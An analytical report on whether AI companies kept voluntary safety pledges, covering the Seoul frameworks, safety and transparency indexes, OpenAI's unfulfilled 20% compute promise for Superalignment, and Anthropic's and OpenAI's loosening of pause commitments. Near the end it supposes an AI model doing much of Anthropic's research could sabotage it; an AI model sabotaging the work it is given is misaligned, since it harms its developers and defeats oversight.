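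The promise not to develop or deploy, which sounds like the strongest in either pledge, depends on a threshold that the company chooses, with "input from trusted actors" such as its home government. The company also judges whether a model has crossed it. If a company defines intolerable risk as a model that can give a novice complete instructions for making a pathogen, and its next model gives nearly complete ones, it can release that model without breaking the promise. It can also change the threshold before the model after that. People outside the company would not necessarily know how close the model had come to the threshold in testing.

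The promise to publish a framework was easier to check. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of published frameworks, shows how the 20 companies stood soon after the deadline:

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Had published a framework before Seoul | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Published between Seoul and the end of 2024 | Magic, Naver |
| Published in February 2025, around the deadline | Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (a draft) |
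| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung |
| Had published nothing | 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, Nvidia, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Ten of the original 16 signatories had published a framework for severe risks, if xAI's draft counts. IBM had only summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung's document covered AI that runs on its devices. Nvidia published its framework late. xAI said it would finish its draft within three months, but missed that deadline in May 2025 and published the final version in August.

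Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The same index gave Mistral a failing grade on safety frameworks and recommended that it publish a full framework. Both companies were nearly 16 months past the deadline, and neither had faced a penalty under the pledge.

Companies could meet the deadline by publishing a framework that committed them to little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave the twelve frameworks it reviewed a median score of about 18%, and found many commitments too vague to tell whether a company had kept them. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every point would have scored 54%, so most could have promised much more just by adopting what other companies had already published.

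### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model. Subscribers could use it at once and all users of the Gemini app within days, but Google published no model card (its term for a system card). Google had told the White House that it would publish reports for all "new significant model public releases". At Seoul it had also promised to be open with the public about how it assessed risks and whether outsiders took part.

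Critics accused Google of breaking both promises. Google replied that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that documentation would follow when the model became generally available. On 16 April, 22 days after the launch, it published a model card of about six pages. Several AI policy experts told TechCrunch that the card had too little detail to show whether the model was safe, and noted that it did not mention Google's safety framework. Google said it kept some results of its dangerous-capability tests for a separate audit.

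A much fuller technical report appeared in June with the general release. It said that the model had not reached any critical capability level in Google's framework but had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks.

The dispute resumed in August 2025, when 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaching the Seoul commitments. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, organised the letter. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's institute (by then renamed the AI Security Institute), had examined Gemini 2.5.

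Google is right that neither pledge requires a report on the day of a launch, and it published its first card before the date it had originally given. But calling the model "experimental" is a weak excuse when millions of people can use it. The label doesn't change how much the model can help a criminal, and a business needs the test results before it decides whether to rely on the model. Google may have tested the model thoroughly before March, but for three weeks outsiders had only its word for that.

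A rubric like that of Wang and colleagues would not record this lapse, because it scores whether a company has published a report, and Google eventually did.

Different gaps in the pledges allowed other developers to publish safety documentation after release or not at all. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card about six weeks later.

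### The AI Safety Index

More recent evidence comes from two scorecards that cover much more than the pledges. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, publishes the AI Safety Index about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, from public documents and a company questionnaire, and sorted it into 37 indicators in six domains. Seven reviewers, among them the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, then graded each company in each domain on the American school scale, and the institute averaged their grades.

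The scorecards for July 2026 and for December 2025, the latter in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), give these results:

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety frameworks, July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | C | D |
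| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | D- | F |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F (0.33) | F | F |

"Existential safety" means a company's plans for keeping control of AI far more capable than today's. No company scored above a D+ for it, and the reviewers called existing efforts "entirely inadequate".

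Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C because its score fell by 0.03, and the number of indicators rose from 35 to 37 between editions. xAI's and DeepSeek's scores fell much more, by over half a point each.

Unlike Wang and colleagues, the reviewers could consider what companies did as well as what they published. They concluded that leaders' reassurances at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded from this that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had established a lasting alternative.

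But the grades depend heavily on the reviewers' judgement. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give the evidence, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how far the seven disagreed. Several reviewers have long campaigned for stricter control of AI. One of them, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" in a statement published with the results. A panel less worried about losing control of AI might have given higher grades for existential safety, but it would probably still not have ranked Mistral above Anthropic.

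Companies have said little in public against the index. Google DeepMind told the Guardian that the July 2025 edition did not take all of its safety work into account. That may well be right, since the index relies on public evidence and on what companies choose to put in the questionnaire. But DeepMind could fix much of the problem by publishing more. When Reuters asked xAI for comment on the December 2025 edition, it answered "Legacy Media Lies", apparently an automatic reply.

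### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) addresses the narrower question of how much a company discloses about its main model. Companies can score up to 100 points: 34 for disclosing what goes into the model, such as training data and computing power, 30 for the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and 36 for its use and effects. The researchers ask each company for a report and compile one themselves if it declines. Companies can respond to their draft scores before publication.

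The 13 companies in the December 2025 edition averaged 41 points, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Among the large developers, OpenAI lost 14 points in a year, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Google, assessed on Gemini 2.5, lost six.

The fall in the average score overstates the decline in transparency. Four companies were new to the index, and all scored badly. The other nine averaged about 49, so the newcomers account for roughly half of the drop. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, explains that the researchers also rewrote the indicators and made several harder, so a company could have lost points without disclosing any less. Some companies did disclose less, however. In 2024 AI21 Labs revealed the computing power and energy it had used to train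 its model, but in 2025 it did not.

The clearest change is that 74% of the companies the team approached agreed to submit a report in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025. Anthropic and Mistral were among those that stopped. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures how much effort a company put into answering. A developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars can easily spare the staff to fill in a form, even if they may have better uses for their time, and its refusal leaves outsiders knowing less.

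Wan and colleagues found that companies usually publish evaluations of their models' risks but say too little about their methods for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. Such overlap can inflate a score because the model has already seen some of the test material. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all ranked in the middle. The researchers suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one.

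A company's rank depends on what the scorers ask. OpenAI ranked first on the White House commitments but second to last among the six companies that the transparency index has scored in every edition. IBM leads the transparency index by a wide margin, yet it scored only 53% on the White House commitments and had not published a framework for severe risks by early 2025. The two assessments share a scoring method and two researchers, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, so they are not fully independent.

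### What the pledges achieved

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said in a statement quoted in Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2024* that the Seoul commitments would "ensure" that leading companies provided transparency and accountability on their plans. The missing frameworks soon showed that this claim was too strong. When Computer Weekly asked the UK's technology department whether voluntary pledges were enough, it replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" and called them a historic first.

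Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who led an international scientific report on its risks, was more careful. In Tech Monitor he welcomed the Seoul pledge as an important step towards international governance but said regulation would have to accompany it.

The best evidence for the defenders is the timing of the frameworks. Only three of the 20 Seoul signatories had published one before the summit. Six more did so within about a fortnight of the Paris deadline, and it is hard to believe that they would all have chosen that fortnight without the deadline. It seems to have worked because the signatories had promised a definite, public act by a set date, so a journalist could quickly check who had missed it.

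The frameworks also let outsiders compare developers. METR (2025) found that they shared elements such as capability thresholds, measures to protect model weights and conditions for halting deployment. Reviewers could then identify weaknesses in each company's version and point to a rival that had done better. Lawmakers have since built on the frameworks, and California now requires the largest developers to publish one and follow it.

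Publication alone is still weak evidence that a company is careful. xAI published a framework, but the AI Safety Index gave the company a failing grade overall, partly because its procedures did not link a breached threshold to a decision about release. A framework takes so little effort to write that many careless companies will write one too. Publication is useful to outsiders because it puts a company's intentions on record, so they can check whether its later conduct contradicts them.

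## OpenAI's promise of computing power for safety research and the departures of 2024

In July 2023, the month it joined the White House commitments, OpenAI announced a new research group, the Superalignment team, and promised to put 20% of its computing power into the problem the group would work on. Ten months later OpenAI closed the team, and both of its leaders left.

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what people intend. The team's goal was to solve it within four years for superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. OpenAI admitted in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it had no way to control such a system, which it thought could arrive within the decade. It planned to build an automated researcher about as good as a human one and then run it on the problem with vast amounts of computing power, or compute. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and OpenAI's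 chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment.

Compute was scarce, and OpenAI could have used it for products, so giving a fifth of it to safety research would have been credible evidence of its commitment. Leike tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). But OpenAI gave up almost nothing by making the announcement, and would lose the use of the compute only as it delivered it.

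### What the 20% meant

OpenAI worded the promise in two ways. At the top of its post, right after introducing the Superalignment team, it said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort", which a reader would assume meant the team's own work. Further down, it said it would dedicate the same share "over the next four years" to solving superintelligence alignment, a broader purpose to which it expected many teams to contribute. Under that wording, OpenAI could give some of the compute to other teams.

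OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured "to date", meaning by July 2023, so the promise would not grow with the company. OpenAI did not publish that total or explain whether it included chips on order. Some readers missed the restriction. The South China Morning Post, for example, described the promise as 20% of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years".

There was also no schedule for providing the computing power. One person familiar with the team told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never learned whether it would get 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

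An example with invented numbers shows how much these gaps matter. Suppose OpenAI had 10,000 chips in July 2023 and doubled that number every year. A chip-year is one chip running for a year.

| Reading of the promise | Chips in year 1 | Chips in year 4 | Total chip-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of all the chips OpenAI has each year | 2,000 | 16,000 | 30,000 |
| 20% of the July 2023 chips, every year | 2,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
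| 5% of the July 2023 chips, every year | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| 1% of them for three years, then 17% | 100 | 1,700 | 2,000 |

The most generous reading of OpenAI's promise would give safety research fifteen times as much computing power as the least generous. Under the least generous reading, 2,000 chip-years, OpenAI would keep its promise by using about 1.3% of its total computing over the four years for safety research.

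OpenAI named nobody to check any of this and did not promise a progress report.

### What the team received

Kahn's article appeared in Fortune on 21 May 2024, four days after the team's closure became public. About half a dozen anonymous sources told him that the team never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team received a much smaller share of the ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Teams could ask for extra capacity between budgets, but the sources said that managers routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

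The team did publish research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. According to one source, the shortage of computing power held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

In a similar press account carried by OODA Loop, a member of the team says that OpenAI often denied requests for a fraction of the promised compute. According to Tech Brew's summary of a 2026 New Yorker investigation, the team's share was around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

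These accounts have weaknesses. Most of the sources were close to the team, research groups nearly always want more compute, and the same people may have spoken to more than one reporter. Kahn's sources also disagreed about timing. Five said the problem worsened after the November 2023 board dispute, in which Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman, while another said it had existed from the start. However, Leike complained about compute under his own name, and OpenAI could have answered all of these accounts by publishing how much compute the team received.

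It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise. If the compute had been spread evenly over the four years, the team would have been due a little over 4% of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023 by the time it closed. If The New Yorker's 1% to 2% is a share of the same total, the team got less than half of that. But OpenAI had not promised an even schedule, and the four years run until July 2027, so it could still say that the rest is coming. That defence fits the wording of the promise better than it fits OpenAI's plan to solve the problem within four years, because compute that mostly arrived in the fourth year would have come too late for much of the research.

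### OpenAI's answer to the senators

In a letter dated 22 July 2024, Brian Schatz and four other senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would honour the 20% commitment (US Senate, 2024). If so, they wanted to know what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage of its computing power it was devoting to safety research.

OpenAI replied that it would continue to uphold its promise "over multiple years", as paraphrased in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). It also maintained that the commitment had always covered safety work throughout the company, not just one team. Its answer about the commitment gave no amounts or dates. The senators had asked for the true percentage only if OpenAI did not intend to keep the promise, so by saying that it would, the company avoided having to give one.

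Altman repeated the claim on 1 August, writing that "as we said last july", OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company" (Engadget, *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*).

OpenAI had not quite said that. It has a fair point about the team, because the 2023 post did expect contributions from many teams. But the compute was for superintelligence alignment, and OpenAI described the new team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of models like ChatGPT. If any safety effort counts, OpenAI can include the compute it uses to stop ChatGPT from giving dangerous instructions, which it would have needed anyway to sell the product. That makes the broader promise much easier to keep, and outsiders still can't check it.

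### Who left and why

OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. On 17 May Leike explained his resignation, saying that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's priorities for some time and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and was sometimes "struggling for compute". OpenAI then told the team's remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was closing the team and moving them to other groups.

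Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their concern about AI safety who had recently left. Their reasons varied:

| Person | Work at OpenAI | Left in 2024 | Reason known at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Superalignment co-lead | May | Safety, priorities and compute |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance research | April | Lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly |
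| Ilya Sutskever | Superalignment co-lead | May | No public safety reason |
| William Saunders | Superalignment | February | None given |
| Ryan Lowe | Alignment research | March | No public safety reason |
| Cullen O'Keefe | Policy research | April | No public safety reason; joined a research institute |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Superalignment | April | Reportedly fired over an alleged leak |
| Pavel Izmailov | Superalignment | April | Reportedly fired over an alleged leak |

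Only two of the eight had publicly blamed OpenAI's approach to safety by the time the team closed. Aschenbrenner later said that OpenAI dismissed him after he sent the board a memo about poor security, and that the "leak" contained nothing confidential. Outsiders cannot tell whether his account or OpenAI's is right.

More researchers left over the summer, including John Schulman, another co-founder. In August, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as a person, had left. This count comes from a critic of OpenAI, and some of the staff may have left because of the attractive offers that researchers at successful AI companies get from rivals.

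Office politics may explain some of the departures. Sutskever had been on the losing side of the board dispute, and Leike, Kokotajlo, O'Keefe and Aschenbrenner apparently didn't sign the staff letter demanding Altman's return. People who distrust a chief executive often leave once he has won, regardless of the safety budget. But office politics can't explain the refused requests, which other people also described. It also partly overlaps with the safety explanation, since Kahn's sources said that only Sutskever had enough influence to get the team its compute.

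### The exit agreements

The fact that six people gave no safety reason for leaving is much weaker evidence in OpenAI's favour because of the documents OpenAI asked departing staff to sign.

OpenAI paid its employees partly in equity, a financial stake in the company. Once employees have worked long enough for their equity to vest, they normally keep it for good. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed, in a description that Willison reproduces, that OpenAI's exit agreement prohibited former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and then broke the terms, could lose all of their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called the threat "egregious and unusual".

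Kokotajlo refused to sign, risking equity that TIME puts at about $2 million and that he estimated at 85% or more of his family's net worth. His refusal is strong evidence that he meant what he said about OpenAI, because few people would risk so much for a complaint they didn't believe. He could still have been wrong about the company. He could speak only about what he had seen as a governance researcher, and he remained bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining.

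Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he "did not know this was happening". Vox then published leaked papers. According to Business Insider, they included incorporation documents for the company that handled OpenAI's equity, which gave that company sweeping powers over the equity. The documents were dated 10 April 2023 and signed by Altman. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* concluded that Altman did know. His signature doesn't prove that, since chief executives sign long legal documents that they haven't read closely, but it does show that he had the chance to know. If he didn't know, OpenAI was threatening its former staff for at least a year without its chief executive noticing, which is a reason to put less trust in his other assurances.

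On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. Quartz quotes its promise to remove non-disparagement clauses from the standard exit papers and to release former employees from existing ones. The exception was mutual clauses, which also restrain the company and which OpenAI kept the right to enforce. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered most former employees.

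The senators also asked OpenAI to rule out punishing critics by excluding them from share sales. OpenAI's shares don't trade on an exchange, so employees can usually sell them only in sales that the company arranges. OpenAI replied by repeating that it would not cancel vested equity, which did not address exclusion from sales.

OpenAI changed its exit terms within about a week of Piper's first story, after using them for much longer without anyone outside the company knowing. Unlike the missing compute, the exit terms were written down, so one person with a copy could prove what they were.

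### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two were from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The letter argued that companies know far more about their systems' risks than they have to disclose, so their staff are among the few people who can hold them to account. Whistleblower protections mostly cover reports of illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet subject to any law.

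They asked advanced AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. not to prohibit criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested pay
2. to give current and former staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
3. to support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may also speak to the public if they protect trade secrets
4. not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

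The fourth request is the most contentious, because a company can't easily plan its business if any employee may decide that a secret concerns public safety. The signatories tried to limit it by accepting that people should use the internal process first, once an adequate one exists, and should not release more than necessary. Saunders, one of the signatories, explains in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that the aim is to deal with concerns without having to trust the company to handle them alone.

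The letter contains no specific allegation about an unsafe model, so it adds little evidence on whether OpenAI was careless. It is better evidence on how freely employees can share information, because four people inside OpenAI thought it too risky to put their names to a fairly mild set of requests, less than two weeks after the company had withdrawn its threat to their equity.

On 1 August, Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman about the agreements. He cited a Washington Post report in which whistleblowers accused OpenAI of illegally barring staff from airing safety risks.

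### Safety teams after Superalignment

OpenAI said it closed the team because it was "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts". In their reply to Leike, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, said they wanted a "very tight feedback loop" between safety work and the models under development, with rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities". They had less faith in working out in theory how to make much more powerful future models safe.

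There is a reasonable case for spreading safety researchers across other teams. Researchers who work beside the people training a model can find a fault while it is still easy to fix, and their methods have to work on real systems. A separate safety team can also become isolated, as the Superalignment team's trouble getting compute illustrates. But work on the next release tends to crowd out work on problems that may be years away. A scattered group also has no budget of its own and no leader whose resignation would make the news. Closing the team also removed the people best placed to notice that the compute promised to them, the 20%, had not arrived.

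At the end of May 2024, OpenAI formed a safety and security committee led by board members, including Altman. Critics objected that he was helping to police himself. He left the committee that September (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*). His departure made the committee more independent, but it supervises safety decisions and does not do the research that OpenAI had promised to fund.

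There is less evidence about the other teams. OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness team when its leader, Miles Brundage, left after six years at the company. Brundage was later lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. Intelligibberish's blog post *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* (2026) describes a six-person Mission Alignment team that was supposed to turn safety principles into daily practice. OpenAI dissolved it in February 2026 after 16 months. According to the post, Altman gave up responsibility for safety a few weeks later to concentrate on data centres. The post also changes Fortune's "nearly half" of safety staff to "more than half", so its other details need some caution.

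Three closures in under two years look bad, but companies that grow this fast reorganise constantly, and staff may continue the same research under another manager. OpenAI's answers to The New Yorker are more worrying. According to Tech Brew, when the magazine asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, a representative answered, "That's not, like, a thing." One representative's confusion doesn't prove that nobody at OpenAI does such research, but Altman's own answer was vague too. He said the company would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

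### A version that outsiders could have checked

OpenAI could have written the promise like this:

> In every quarter until July 2027, OpenAI will reserve at least X chip-hours for research on aligning superintelligence. Work on the safety of current products does not count. If the Superalignment team closes, the hours pass to the people who continue its research. Within 60 days of each quarter's end, an outside accounting firm will publish the percentage of X that OpenAI provided and the number of requests it refused.

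X would be a sixteenth of 20% of the July 2023 base, because there are sixteen quarters in four years. If OpenAI wanted to keep the size of that base secret from its rivals, it could tell only the accountants, who would publish percentages. The contract would need to specify a type of chip as the standard, so that an hour on an older, slower chip counted for less. OpenAI already set compute budgets every quarter, so it presumably had most of the records.

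Under a fixed quota, a new team may not be able to use its full share at first, and researchers might run pointless experiments to avoid losing it. Letting unused hours carry over for a few quarters would help with both problems. The accountants would have the most trouble checking which research counts, since a company could relabel ordinary product work as alignment research. They would need a technical adviser to read a sample of the projects. Even if OpenAI delivered all the computing power it promised, that would not show that the research had succeeded.

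A company that didn't intend to hand over the compute would have had good reason to refuse these terms, because the accountants would soon have exposed it. Their first report on a full quarter, covering October to December 2023, would have come out by the end of February 2024, while the team still existed.

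## Promises to pause and how they changed

In September 2023, two months after signing the White House commitments, Anthropic went further on its own and promised to stop making its models more capable whenever its safeguards fell behind. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, calls this promise "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the plan. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the promise with a narrower one that depends on what its rivals do.

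### The 2023 policy

The promise was part of the first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's safety framework. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous germs. A program that only plays chess would be ASL-1. Anthropic put its Claude 2 model at ASL-2, the level for models with early signs of dangerous abilities but no real risk of catastrophe. It defined catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it scored 50% on tasks that tested for an early ability to copy itself and survive without human help.

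Each level had two sets of safeguards. Anthropic had to have the containment measures, mostly security against theft, ready before it trained a model at that level, and the deployment measures ready before anyone used the model. For ASL-3, the deployment measures required testing in which world-class experts spent dozens of hours on each topic trying to get dangerous help from the model and failed.

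Anthropic would test a model each time its "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better training methods, had quadrupled. It designed the tests to give a warning at about a sixth of the dangerous level. If the danger began at 600 units, the tests should give a warning from about 100. A model that passed at 99 would next be tested at 396, well short of 600.

If a test gave a warning and the containment measures weren't ready, Anthropic had to pause training and investigate. It could resume if the test proved too cautious and it had written better tests into the policy. Otherwise it had to wait until the containment measures were ready. If the model had already passed the next level, staff had to lock down its weights while executives considered deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

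Anthropic wrote in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. It allowed one exception, for an extreme emergency in which an actor such as a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe with AI. Even then, it would loosen its rules only in consultation with governments, and would explain itself publicly as far as it could.

### How the promise weakened before 2026

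Anthropic could rewrite the policy at any time with its board's approval, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It did so several times, according to its revision history (Anthropic, 2026). In October 2024 it admitted some small lapses, including finishing a round of tests three days late, and extended the interval between tests from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped its commitment to define the tests for each new level before reaching the level below. In May 2025, the month it first switched on its ASL-3 safeguards, it decided that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

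Anthropic disclosed the lapses voluntarily and gave a reason for each change, for example that rushed tests are worse. But all three changes made the policy easier to comply with.

The most important change before 2026 is in a footnote to the May 2025 version. Anthropic wrote there that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. It argued that its own models would then add little to the risk, and said it would acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act. So the promise that Anthropic dropped in 2026 had already been conditional for some time, although the main text still committed it to pause training until its security was good enough.

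| | September 2023 | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic would hold back if | its safeguards were behind the model's level | its security was behind the model's level | its rivals were far behind, or all had strong safeguards |
| If tests were inconclusive | pause training while it investigated | treat the model as dangerous | use its judgement |
| Careless rivals | no excuse, except in an emergency | a possible reason to lower safeguards | no commitment to delay |

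### When Anthropic would now hold back

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to delay in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

In the first case, Anthropic has such a model or is about to have one, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The duty ends if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead.

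In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument for its own model. Anthropic will then delay until its safeguards are at least as good as its competitors'.

It also promises to make a "significant effort" to match a rival that finds a much better safeguard at a reasonable cost, but does not necessarily promise a delay.

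Neither situation covers a close race with at least one careless or secretive competitor. The market of 2026 looks a lot like that, with several companies within months of each other and some getting failing grades in the AI Safety Index. The two situations also leave out a model that could help make a biological weapon but is not good enough at AI research to count as highly capable. Anthropic plans to keep its existing protections for such models, and *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, stresses that the company did not lower any safeguard already in place. The company gave up a promise about models more dangerous than today's.

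Under the new policy, uncertainty is also mostly a reason to continue, whereas it used to be a reason to stop. The May 2025 version required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it could not show that the model was safely below it. Now Anthropic needs clear or strong evidence about other companies before any duty to delay begins, and it admits that it will often lack the information. The second situation is particularly hard to establish because it requires evidence about every serious competitor. If there were five, and each had an independent 80% chance of providing strong evidence, the chance that all five would do so would be only about 33%.

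Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four more times by July 2026. In April it added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases, which it called a clarification, since nothing had ever prevented it from pausing. The July version matters more because it narrows the definition of a highly capable model. If AI tools made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but other sources of progress ran out and the overall pace stayed flat, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed. It reasons that a flat trend will probably stay flat, and that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. That's a fair argument about runaway improvement, but a model doing that much of Anthropic's research would also have many chances to sabotage it, and neither commitment to delay would apply.

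### Roadmaps and Risk Reports

Anthropic added two kinds of public document to make up for the weaker promise. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic says these are "not hard commitments", but it will publish its progress and try not to weaken a goal just because it can't reach it. In April 2026 it reported that it had met two of the goals, by launching ambitious research projects on security and writing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Launching a project is an easy goal to meet, and Anthropic has since replaced it with more detailed goals for the projects themselves.

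A Risk Report, due every three to six months, covers all of Anthropic's public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. Anthropic must estimate the overall risk, explain why the benefits justify it, and disclose any important departure from the safeguards described in the previous report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, normally approve the report. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models create the risk anyway, the board and the Trust must approve it too.

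Anthropic must get an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and the company has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. The reviewers see almost everything, must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and can publish criticism. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to demand a review at any time, though that review may be private.

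These documents are easier to check than the old promise in one respect, because anyone can notice if a Risk Report is late, as with the Seoul frameworks. A report also gives outsiders some idea of how much risk Anthropic is running now, but it doesn't oblige the company to stop if the risk is high.

### Similar clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI had made its own safeguards depend on its rivals ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. Its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for capabilities that could cause severe harm, which OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines much as Anthropic defined catastrophe in 2023. When OpenAI revised it in April 2025, it added that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* attaches four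 conditions. OpenAI would first

1. confirm rigorously that the risk landscape had changed
2. acknowledge the adjustment publicly
3. judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
4. keep its safeguards at a more protective level

The second condition is the most useful to outsiders, because they would at least find out that OpenAI had lowered its safeguards. The third is weaker than it sounds, because once a careless rival has released a dangerous model, OpenAI can nearly always argue that one more adds little risk. The fourth keeps OpenAI's safeguards from being the weakest, but how far they can fall still depends on the least careful company. If OpenAI's safeguards rate 10 on some scale and a rival releases a comparable model with safeguards of 6, OpenAI could drop to 7. If a second rival then released one with safeguards of 3, OpenAI could drop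 to 4.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after OpenAI published it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the same period, concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" anyway and notes that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI was still rewriting the framework in August 2026, when it suspected that a model called Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking.

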